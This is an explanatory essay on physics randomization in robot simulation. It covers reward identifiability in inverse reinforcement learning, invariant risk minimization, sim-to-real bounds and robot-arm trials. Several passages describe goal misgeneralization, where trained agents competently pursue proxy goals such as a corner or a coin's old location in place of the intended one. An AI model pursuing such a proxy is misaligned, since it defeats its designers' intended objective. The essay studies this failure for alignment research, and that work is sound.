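# What physics randomization in robot simulation reveals about learned goal invariance

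## What physics randomization changes and what counts as a robot's goal

Physics randomization, often called dynamics randomization, is a method of training robot controllers in simulation. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so engineers train the controller in many simulations, drawing the masses, friction, delays and motor strengths of each at random. A controller that copes with all of them has a fair chance of coping with the real robot too. The method is one of the standard ways to achieve sim-to-real transfer, which means using a controller trained in simulation on a real robot. Its roots predate deep learning. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first such transfer, in 1995, after they added random noise to sensors and actuators during learning.

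Controllers trained with randomized physics often keep doing their task when the physics changes. If an arm still delivers an object to its target on both a slick table and a sticky one, has it learned a stable goal? Goal invariance means that behavior keeps serving the same objective when the physics or the setting changes. The question matters outside robotics because some proposals for making an AI's values robust also rely on training in varied worlds. Answering it takes care because the method varies one part of the task while holding another constant, and because researchers use the word "goal" for at least three different things.

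### A puck, a table and a target

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a seven-jointed arm to push a puck across a table to a target spot. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

The state *s* is a list of 52 numbers giving the positions and speeds of the joints, the position of the gripper, and the puck's position, orientation and speeds. An action *a* is seven numbers, each an adjustment to the target angle of one joint. The transition dynamics, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. *P* represents the physics, such as how far the puck slides when the gripper nudges it.

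The reward function *R* represents the intended task as a numerical score that training maximizes. In the puck task, the reward is 0 when the puck is within seven centimeters of the target and −1 otherwise. The return is the total reward over an episode of 100 steps, or about four seconds, so an episode in which the puck never gets that close scores −100. The policy π is the learned rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. Here it is a neural network with memory, which training adjusts to raise the expected return.

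### The training objective

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a set of physical parameters, μ, from a distribution ρ. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 of them. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter of its default to four times the default, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times. The puck weighed between 100 and 400 grams (the real one weighs about 200), with a friction coefficient between 0.1 and 5. The delay between actions also varied from one step to the next. The policy never receives μ, so it has a memory that lets it infer what it needs from recent states and actions.

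Training then maximizes the expected return over the sampled parameters:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[G(\pi,\mu)\big], \qquad G(\pi,\mu) = \int \big(R(s_0,a_0) + R(s_1,a_1) + \dots + R(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\big)\; p(\tau \mid \pi,\mu)\, d\tau$$

Here τ is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode of *T* steps. *G* is the average return over the trajectories that the policy produces under one set of physical parameters, and *J* averages *G* over the parameters. The probability of a trajectory factors like this:

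$$p(\tau \mid \pi, \mu) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \mu)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The parameters μ enter through *P* and nowhere else. They do not appear in *R*. A stickier puck makes reward harder to earn, but the condition for earning it is the same in every simulated world. (The target spot also changes from episode to episode, so strictly the reward is a fixed rule applied to the puck's position and the current target. The training procedure draws the target separately from μ.)

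Because the objective is an average, a policy can do badly under rare physics and make up for it under common physics. Some variants focus training on the bad cases instead. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes two such methods, optimizing the lower tail of returns and having a learned adversary push the robot. He and Xu judge the extra caution useful when the target conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but think it needlessly reduces performance otherwise.

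Most of the field chooses to hold *R* constant, though the mathematics doesn't require it. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) treats the simulator and the real world as two decision problems with the same states, actions and reward that differ only in *P*. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies gravity and friction while keeping the reward function fixed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says more cautiously that moving from simulation to reality changes the dynamics, the observations and the distribution of states, "but likely not the reward". Muratore and colleagues use a general notation in which the reward may also depend on the physical parameters.

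The engineers chose to keep the objective constant during training, so its constancy is not a finding about the policy. A constant reward can also be wrong throughout training. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the mismatch between simulator and world into gaps of observation, action, transition and reward, where a reward gap means that the simulated reward does not faithfully reflect the real objective. The puck reward depends only on the puck's distance from the target. If the arm's owner also cared about scratches on the table, randomizing friction would not add that concern to the reward.

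### Physics, appearance and layout

Physics randomization is a form of domain randomization, in which engineers randomize any part of the training environment. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) distinguishes randomization of physical properties, such as mass and joint friction, from visual randomization of lighting, textures and backgrounds. A third category is layout, meaning where the objects, walls and targets are when an episode begins. Formally, physics randomization changes the transition function *P*, visual randomization changes the function from states to observations, and layout randomization changes the distribution of starting states.

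Published systems often mix these kinds of variation. The puck study counts as physics randomization, but it also varies the layout, since the puck starts at random places and the target moves. Appearance plays no part because a motion-capture system tracked the puck's location and the policy received no images.

The mixture matters because each kind of variation rules out different mistakes. If the target had always been the far left corner of the table, "push the puck to the target" and "push the puck to the far left corner" would earn identical rewards under every mass and friction coefficient, and varying all 95 randomized parameters would not favor either goal. The corner would be a proxy goal, one that calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Telling the two apart requires situations where pursuing the proxy scores worse than pursuing the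 intended goal, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls "distinguishing levels." Here, that requires changing the layout by moving the target.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a version that depends on appearance. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well. Telling the two goals apart would take a blue door or a red object that is not a door, and making the floors slippery would not help.

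Randomizing physics does eliminate some proxies. A policy that sweeps the gripper forward at a fixed speed for two seconds may deliver the puck under one friction coefficient and miss under most others. Randomization therefore pushes the policy away from fixed motions and toward outcomes, which is a step toward a goal in the ordinary sense. But when several outcomes coincided in training, randomization doesn't determine which of them the policy learns to pursue.

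### Three senses of "goal"

Much of the robotics literature treats the reward function as the goal. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), for instance, defines the reward as "encoding the task objective". In this sense, "goal" describes the training setup. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the system's actions no longer depend on the reward.

"Goal" can also mean the target that a policy receives as input. Peng and colleagues gave their network the target's coordinates along with the state, which makes it a goal-conditioned policy. A single policy needs such an input to work across episodes with different rewards, just as a self-driving car needs a destination for each trip.

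The target's stability across different physics is close to trivial because the experimenters give the arm the target again at every step. They also separated the target from the physics by hand when they designed the network. The part with a memory, which is meant to infer the dynamics, does not receive the target because they reasoned that the target carries no information about the dynamics. The policy had to learn to treat the target coordinates as the place where the puck should end up on any table.

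The remaining sense is the objective that best explains what the policy does. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioral objective and define it as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning (working backward from behavior to a reward) would recover. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) contrast it with the intended objective, the reward used in training. Goal invariance is a claim about the behavioral objective, the only one of the three that could differ from what the engineers wrote down.

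The behavioral objective is also the hardest to pin down. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a bottle cap has the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is useless. The concept is useful only where a short description of an outcome predicts behavior in many circumstances. Behavior can also at best identify a family of rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats a reward function as one way of writing down a preference over policies, and the same preference can be written in many ways. For example, adding progress bonuses of the right mathematical form to a reward, with matching penalties for backsliding, leaves the optimal behavior unchanged.

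None of this shows what mechanism produces the behavior. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) reserve the phrase "internally-represented goals" for policies that consistently select behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes. A controller could have a clear behavioral objective without such goals if it had only a rich set of reflexes that happen to bring it to the target.

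Abel and Ho describe a classic test from animal psychology in which experimenters let a rat learn its way to water in a maze and then move the water. They take the rat's behavior as evidence of a goal if it soon stops going to the old place, and as evidence of a habit if it keeps going. Physics randomization instead tests whether an outcome still comes about when the means of reaching it change. Because *R* stays the same, the outcome never becomes worthless, so the test cannot show whether the behavior would stop if the outcome lost its value. Giving the arm a new target is closer to the rat test, but the arm has practiced on random targets throughout training.

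### Failures of skill and failures of goal

A policy that scores badly under new conditions may have lost its skill or may be applying that skill to a different goal. Suppose the arm faces a puck far heavier than any in training. If the gripper stalls and the puck stops halfway, the arm has failed in skill. If the arm adjusts its push and sets the puck down neatly in the wrong corner, it has pursued the wrong goal. This second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent that did well in training competently pursues a proxy goal in a new situation. The standard example is a game-playing agent that ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level.

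The low score is the same in both cases, so the definitions have to look further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, and that its behavior fit some other goal instead. Without that capability the case counts as a failure of skill. Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical criterion. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ:

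- an "agent" explanation, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), which averages over possible reward functions and asks how probable τ is for something that pursues each of them;
- a "device" explanation, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), which averages over policies treated as plain rules with no objective behind them.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation is, on average, more probable. Whether a case qualifies depends on the prior weights given to the rewards and rules, and one natural version of the agent term is intractable to compute for realistic networks. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, still find no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They also warn that an observer may conclude from consistent failure that a system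 lacks a goal when it actually lacks the capability to achieve it.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that skill corresponds roughly to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to the reward function. If that is right, physics randomization affects almost only skill. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned parts, a model of transitions and a model of reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the transition model makes the policy better at reaching the wrong outcome. After thorough training in randomized physics, an arm that had learned to favor the far left corner would get the puck there on almost any table.

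### Two meanings of "varied world models"

Proposals to make AI values robust often appeal to training or testing across varied world models, and the phrase has two meanings.

Physics randomization is one way to train an agent in many different environments. *Broadening the training set for alignment* applies this idea to language models in a proposal in which developers would widen both the kinds of decision that appear in training and the contexts around them. It cites as a precedent a drone study in which varying wall textures, lighting and furniture greatly helped transfer from simulation to reality.

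It can also mean changes in the agent's own world model, which it uses to predict what will happen. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong gives the example of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When physicists dropped the ether, they had to fit results stated in terms of it into a new framework. A goal defined in terms of a discarded concept would have the same problem. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman call it model splintering when features and concepts that are valid in one world model break down in another, and value splintering when a value function or goal becomes invalid as a result. In these cases the ontology changes, meaning the set of things and categories that a world model uses to describe the world.

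Many changes to a world model are harmless. Abel and Ho point out that a driver can leave every bike path out of a mental map and still choose the same route. Randomized physics requires some modest updating, since the puck policy's memory has to pick up how the current table behaves, but it only picks up new values for the same quantities. The 52 numbers in the state keep their meaning, and so does "the puck's distance from the target". If the puck broke in two, that phrase would no longer have a definite meaning, and nothing in training would settle which piece to push.

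Value robustness is the property that an AI's values keep referring to the intended things as its circumstances or its understanding change. Some proposals for achieving it would vary the training worlds, and others would prepare a system for changes in its own concepts. Evidence from robots bears most directly on the first kind. Deng and colleagues observe that standard sim-to-real methods, including domain randomization, assume that the simulator and the robot share the same states and actions and differ only in the parameters of their dynamics. Their own work drops part of that assumption. In one of their examples, a simulator describes a walking robot with four numbers for its position and velocity on the floor, while the real machine needs thirty, so a steady stance and a stumble can look identical in the simulator's description. But they still assume that the mapping from the robot's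 full state to the simulator's coarse one is known, whereas an agent whose concepts had splintered would have to find that mapping itself.

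## What theory says about recovering a goal from behavior under varied physics

Theorists have proved that even perfect inverse reinforcement learning cannot uniquely determine a policy's behavioral objective, or reward, from behavior in one environment. Observing agents with the same reward under different transition dynamics narrows the possible rewards, sometimes to a single reward up to an additive constant. Physics randomization provides many different dynamics, so these theorems are the best formal argument that it could reveal a stable goal.

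### Why one environment fits many rewards

An agent is in a corridor with a wall at each end and cheese at the right end. It has two buttons, one for a step left and one for a step right, and it always presses the right-step button. Its reward may be for reaching the cheese, reaching the right end or pressing that button. The reward may even be the same everywhere, since a constant reward makes every behavior optimal.

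*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguities that more observation could remove from those it could not. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes behavior in any environment, so observation can't distinguish between such rewards. It can't rule out a constant reward either. Amin and Singh call these cases representational unidentifiability and consider them superficial. They worry about experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards fit everything observed so far but would lead to different behavior elsewhere. In their example, an agent in a grid maze always takes a shortest path to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* is mildly rewarding too and lies on the way. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. In one altered maze, the agent goes to *y* if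 *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, produces a large family of rewards with the same optimal behavior. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to explain why recovered rewards often fail in new settings. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward *r* with

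$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the agent adds up its discounted rewards over a long run, the potential of each intermediate state enters once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. The optimal policy is therefore the same for every Φ. Without knowledge of the dynamics, Fu and colleagues note, no other kind of change to the reward guarantees this.

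In the corridor, let Φ be the distance from the left wall. If γ is close to 1, the shaped reward adds about one point for each step right and subtracts about one for each step left. Under these dynamics, an observer could equally well describe the bonus as payment for pressing the right button. The two descriptions come apart if someone swaps the buttons. Payment for a step right still leads the agent to the right end, whereas payment for the button now rewards it for moving left. Fu and colleagues show the general problem by writing a shaped reward in terms of states and actions only:

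$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

Here *T*(*s*,*a*) is the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, so this reward depends on the old physics. Under new dynamics it is no longer a shaped version of *r*, and optimizing it can produce the wrong behavior.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how many rewards fit one policy. Their agent maximizes discounted reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for the entropy (randomness) of its choices. Such an agent takes every action some of the time and better actions more often, so its choice frequencies carry information about how much better they are. Even so, for any policy π and any function *v* on the states, exactly one reward *f* makes π optimal and makes *v* its value function, meaning the return the agent can expect from each state onward:

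$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

In this formula, *T* gives the probability of each next state. The observer can choose *v* freely, which leaves one unknown number per state. Counting the quantities gives the same answer. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward has *nk* numbers, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. In a corridor of ten squares, ten numbers stay unknown however long the observer watches. An agent may prefer an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and behavior in one environment reflects only the total.

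### What a second environment adds

A change of dynamics can separate the two, because it alters where an action leads without altering what the action pays. Cao and colleagues' Theorem 2 concerns two agents that have the same reward and act optimally, in the entropy-regularized sense, in environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the two environments differ in the right way, then either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair value-distinguishing. It means that whenever two functions *w* and *w̃* satisfy

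$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') \;=\; \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

at least one of them is constant. If the condition failed, the observer could trade one pattern of future values for another without disturbing either policy.

The corridor and its twin with swapped buttons pass this test. Suppose both have the same discount factor γ, the state is the agent's square, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. The condition then gives one equation per button at each square. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that *w* + *w̃* is equal on any two squares two steps apart, and on each end square and its neighbor, so the sum is constant along the corridor. Adding the equations shows that *w* − *w̃* on each square equals γ times its average over the squares that the buttons lead to. Because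 γ is below 1, the difference must be zero everywhere. Both functions are therefore constant, and the two wirings determine the reward for every combination of square and button, up to a constant. For example, when the buttons are swapped, an agent rewarded for pressing the right button would end up at the left wall, while an agent rewarded for being at the right end would not.

If a policy acted as though it had one reward on slick tables and another on sticky ones, an observer would usually find no single reward that explained both behaviors. In principle, this gives a formal test of goal invariance, but the test is fragile in practice because small errors in estimating the policy or the dynamics can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues note that the size of this effect depends on how well conditioned the system of equations is. Two tables with nearly the same friction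 would make the system badly conditioned.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the condition in a form that a computer can check. They stack the transition matrices of both environments, for all actions, into one large matrix. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when that matrix has rank 2|*S*| − 1, where |*S*| is the number of states. Ordinary variation can be enough to meet this condition. In a grid of 100 squares, they replaced the intended move with a step to a random neighboring square, with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward. They cite robot simulations with varied friction and masses as a common source of such environments.

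Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can impose any dynamics at all. With *d* states, the experimenter needs on the order of log(*d*/ε) experiments to recover the reward to within ε, up to scale and shift, provided that it depends only on the state. The procedure has two stages:

- The experimenter pairs up the states and gives the agent a choice in each pair between staying put and jumping to the partner state. Each experiment halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst one.
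- In every other state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other is a gamble that lands it permanently in either the worst state or the best. The experimenter adjusts the odds by binary search until the agent is indifferent, and the odds then give that state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

No setting of friction or mass can offer a robot a lottery between the best and worst states in its world. Amin and Singh themselves call such an experimenter unrealistic, and they also tested one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze still had an error above 5, more than half the full range. (Moving a wall counts as a change of dynamics here because it changes where a move leads. "Dynamics" in these theorems covers much more than physical parameters.)

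### Rewards for things the agent cannot affect

Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable, even up to a constant, if the state contains an exogenous variable, one that evolves regardless of what the agent does or what else happens. The weather is an example. Suppose a delivery robot's reward includes a hidden bonus for sunny days. The bonus adds the same expected amount to the return of every policy, so in any climate the robot behaves exactly as it would without it. The bonus would affect behavior only if the robot could influence the weather, in which case the weather would no longer be exogenous.

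Because full recovery is often impossible, Rolland and colleagues also ask when a partly recovered reward is good enough. Their answer is another rank condition. Any reward that fits the observed experts will produce optimal behavior in a new environment exactly when watching an expert there would add no information. They illustrate this with a grid in which wind pushes the agent around. The agent's actions don't affect wind direction, so the reward can't be fully recovered. But after they had observed four experts, each under a different wind distribution, further experts added no information, and the recovered reward was good enough to train an optimal policy under new wind distributions. They conjecture that the number four is connected to the number of wind directions.

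An observer can also narrow the choice by assuming more about the reward. In an economic model of a firm's investment, random productivity shocks made the reward impossible to identify from behavior alone. Rolland and colleagues recovered it exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, the existing capital stock and new investment). Doing the same for a robot would require a list of the things it might be pursuing, and that list would omit any proxy goal nobody had thought of.

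### Rewards that transfer to new dynamics

Fu and colleagues instead restrict the candidates by requiring the reward to depend only on the state, as the puck reward does. They call a reward "disentangled" from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics meet a technical requirement called decomposability, then any state-only reward that explains optimal behavior in one environment is disentangled from all dynamics. They also prove that a reward disentangled from all dynamics must be state-only.

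*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later identified cases where recovery fails even though decomposability holds, and replaced that requirement with a rank condition on the transition matrix.

Fu and colleagues recovered rewards from demonstrations in random environments with 16 states and four actions, then trained new policies on those rewards under different dynamics. Policies trained on a reward that depended only on state were optimal, while those trained on a reward that could also depend on actions did little better than chance, because the method had recovered a shaped reward that depended on the original dynamics.

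In a harder test, they recovered a state-only reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forward, then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs. A new policy trained on that reward learned to turn around and crawl with the hind legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so the recovered reward was far from perfect. A policy that imitated the original ant and kept its old behavior did not move forward and scored −59. In this test, transferring the reward and retraining worked better than transferring the finished policy, which is what sim-to-real transfer does.

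### What the theorems hold fixed

All these results keep the states and actions the same across environments, so none covers an agent whose description of the world changes. In the theorems on several environments, the observer also knows each environment's dynamics.

These theoretical results also assume that behavior is optimal, or optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. A trained robot policy is at best close to optimal. A policy trained on randomized physics also starts each episode without knowing which physics it faces, so at first it cannot act like an expert who knows the dynamics.

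Cao and colleagues also assume that every state appears infinitely often in the record of the agent's behavior. The earlier corridor calculation described a state by the agent's square alone, and the cheese never moved, so "the right end" and "the cheese" were two names for one square. If the state also includes the cheese's location, the corridor violates the assumption because half of the possible states never occur. Swapping the buttons yields no information about those states.

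The same problem occurs in training. Suppose the agent scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, half of the levels have swapped buttons, and the agent can see whether the buttons are swapped. The table gives the scores of three simple rules.

| Rule | Normal buttons, cheese at right | Swapped buttons, cheese at right | Average, cheese always at right | Average, cheese at left in 1% of levels |
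|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the right button | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reach the right end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Reach the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Varying the physics eliminates the rule about the button, which loses half its score. The rules about the right end and the cheese remain exactly tied, much as rules about the target and the corner would for a puck whose target never moved.

Moving the cheese to the left breaks the tie between the two rules, but only barely if it happens in 1% of levels. An exactly optimal policy has to go to the cheese, but one that is 99% as good can always go right, and training rarely guarantees anything better. A batch of 100 random levels also has about a 37% chance of containing no level with the cheese at the left, in which case the two rules score the same. "Reach the right end" earns nothing when the cheese is at the left, but this barely lowers its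 average score, which is why minimax-regret training concentrates on the worst level instead of the average.

### Training for invariance directly

Another approach is to make invariance part of the training objective. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed this for prediction problems in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their concern was that a predictor may rely on a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. They assume that the data come from several labeled environments, and they look for features that support the same best predictor in all of them. With *L<sup>e</sup>* for the prediction error in environment *e*, *h* for the function that extracts the features, β for the predictor that uses them and *E* for the number of environments, the problem is

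$$\min_{h,\,\beta}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} L^{e}(h,\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta \in \arg\min_{b} L^{e}(h,b)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Suppose a system has to predict whether a corridor square earns a reward. The cheese is at the right end in 90% of levels in one environment and in 80% in another. A predictor that used only whether the square was the right end would need 90% confidence in the first environment and 80% in the second. No single predictor using that feature would be best in both, so the constraint rules the feature out. A predictor based on whether the square contained the cheese could be the same in both. But if the cheese is at the right end in every level of every environment, "right end" satisfies the constraint as well as "cheese" does.

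The number of environments matters too. The main guarantee in the original paper, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarizes it, covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many are needed in a simple model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two groups of features. Invariant features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while *d<sub>e</sub>* environmental features relate to it differently in each environment. Even with unlimited data from every environment, the results depend on how *E* compares with *d<sub>e</sub>*:

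- If the features mix linearly and *E* is greater than *d<sub>e</sub>*, the method finds the best predictor that uses only the invariant features.
- If the features mix linearly and *E* is at most *d<sub>e</sub>*, the solution relies on environmental features. There is even a predictor that uses nothing else and still has a lower training error than the best invariant one.
- If the features can mix nonlinearly, some predictor nearly satisfies the objective and looks almost perfect in training, yet behaves like an ordinary predictor once the environment differs enough. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label, its accuracy falls to almost zero.

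The nonlinear result shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than environments, so the favorable linear case would be rare.

Randomizing physics gives the simulator a new environment for every episode, but these environments help only if they change the relation between the misleading feature and the reward. A new friction coefficient does not change that relation in a maze, for example, because the cheese stays in the same place.

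### What sim-to-real bounds guarantee

Another body of theory asks how well a policy trained on randomized simulators will perform in reality. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set of decision problems that share their states, actions and reward and differ in their dynamics. One of them, *M*\*, is the real world, but nobody knows which. The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is the return it gives up there:

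$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{M^{*}}(s_1) - V^{\pi}_{M^{*}}(s_1)$$

The first term is the best achievable return from the starting state *s*<sub>1</sub>, and the second is the return π achieves. Both use the same reward function.

Chen and colleagues analyze an ideal policy, the one with the highest average return over the simulators. Suppose there are *m* equally likely simulators and some other policy's loss, its shortfall from the best possible return, is at most *C* in each of them. The ideal policy does at least as well on average, so its losses add up to at most *mC*. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one simulator, including the real one, is also at most *mC*. For this bound to be small, some policy must have a small loss in every simulator. If the simulators are clearly different from one another, a policy can achieve this by using a few steps to test the physics and work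 out which simulator it is in, then acting optimally.

The bound on the gap grows only as a power of the logarithm of the episode length *H* when the simulators are clearly different, and roughly as the square root of *H* otherwise. Even in the second case, the loss per step shrinks toward zero in long episodes. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can improve on square-root growth in the worst case.

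These bounds need several conditions:

- The real world has to be in the simulated set. If the set is infinite, it has to contain simulators close to the real world on which the policy performs similarly.
- The agent must be able to get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. A robot that cannot get up after a fall violates this, and without the condition the gap can grow in proportion to *H*.
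- The policy needs a memory, like the puck policy's.

For an infinite set of simulators, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. Randomizing over a needlessly wide range lowers that probability and loosens the bound.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a better way to choose the range. Engineers record data from the real robot, fit a distribution of physical parameters to it, and train on simulators drawn from that distribution. Under regularity conditions, the fitted distribution narrows onto the true parameters as the data grow. The recordings have to include situations where those parameters make a difference. Otherwise the method can only narrow the choice to a set of parameters that fit the data equally well, much as an observer in one environment is left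 with a set of rewards that explain the behavior equally well. Fickinger and colleagues also tightened the bound by Chen and colleagues for clearly different simulators.

The bounds of Chen and colleagues do not cover continuous controls, which real robots usually have. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), a study of a cart that swings up and balances a pole, notes that, to its authors' knowledge, existing bounds require a finite set of actions. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers continuous controls, but only for linear systems. The controller there minimizes a cost that combines how far the system strays from its target state and how much control effort it uses, each weighted by a matrix. With *N* experiments on the real system and a well-chosen distribution, the excess cost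 of a controller trained by domain randomization shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, the best possible rate. Robust control, which prepares for the worst plausible system, appears to end up somewhat less efficient but can work with less data.

Fujinami and colleagues assume the cost matrices are known, and Fickinger and colleagues use the same reward function in all their simulators. Chen and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to rewards that vary with the physical parameters, but the engineer still supplies the reward, and the bound limits how much of it the policy loses. If every corridor has the cheese at the right end, a policy that heads for the right end and a policy that heads for the cheese both have a gap of zero. If the cheese is at the left end of the real corridor, the real world is not in the simulated set and the bound no longer applies.

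Guarantees about average return also do not ensure that a policy respects every limit the engineers set. *SPiDR* (2025) considers a robot that has to keep a safety cost below a threshold. A policy can stay below the threshold on average over the randomized simulators and still exceed it on the real system. *SPiDR* therefore adds a margin to the safety cost to account for the possible mismatch between the simulators and the real system, and requires the total to stay below the threshold.

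*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to handle situations where demonstrations don't determine what an imitating agent should do. The dynamics and the distribution of starting states may change arbitrarily, while the possible states, actions and costs stay the same. If an expert visits entirely different states in the new environment, even unlimited demonstrations from the old one cannot determine what to do. The method keeps a small set of policies that all fit the demonstrations, follows one of them and stops as soon as any of the others would act differently. To choose these policies, it needs recordings of the states that the expert visits in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions. In the corridor, "reach the right end" and "reach the cheese" would both fit demonstrations in which the cheese was always at the right. With the cheese at the left,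 the two rules require different first steps, so an agent that had kept both would stop there.

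## What robots trained in randomized physics kept doing in the real world

Hardware trials measure the sim-to-real gap, while the theoretical bounds only limit how large it can be. Since 2017, engineers have shown that arms, hands, legged robots and humanoids trained in randomized physics can still do their tasks on real hardware, though often less well than in simulation. In most of these trials the robot received its target as an input, so success shows that a skill carried over to real physics. The trials without a supplied target tell us more about goals, because the policy had more room to pursue something its designers did not intend.

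### Pushing a puck to a supplied target

Peng and colleagues trained a policy for a robot arm in a simulator with 95 randomized parameters. The simulator matched the real arm poorly. Given the same joint commands, the real and simulated arms followed clearly different paths. For the real trials, the researchers placed the puck and the target at random within a 30-centimeter square and counted a trial as a success if the puck ended within seven centimeters of the target. The policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, or 89%, compared with 91% in simulation. A policy trained without randomization failed in all ten of its trials.

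The researchers then changed the physics of the real task by attaching a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced friction and made the puck's contact with the table irregular. The success rate was 91%, about the same as before. The policy also adapted to the situation, sometimes pressing on one side of the puck to tip it up before sliding it, and correcting pushes that overshot the target.

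To find out which parameters mattered, Peng and colleagues trained more policies, each with one source of variation removed, and tested them on the arm. Success fell to 29% (17 trials) with a constant delay between actions and to 25% (12 trials) without simulated sensor noise. It was 48% (27 trials) with constant puck friction and 64% (22 trials) with constant masses for the arm's segments. With so few trials, the ranking is rough, but delay and noise seem to have mattered at least as much as mass and friction.

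A policy with a favorite spot on the table could not have scored 89%. If it had always delivered the puck to the middle of the square, the target would have been close enough only about one time in six. (The weakest policies, at 25% and 29%, are near enough to that figure that their success rates alone can't rule out a favorite spot. A success rate doesn't record where the failed pushes ended.)

The training method also discouraged such a habit. Besides drawing random targets, Peng and colleagues used hindsight experience replay, which recalculates a recorded episode's rewards as if the target had been a place the puck actually reached. They did this for about 80% of the episodes that the policy learned from. The same push could therefore earn different rewards depending on the target coordinates, so the network had to use those coordinates.

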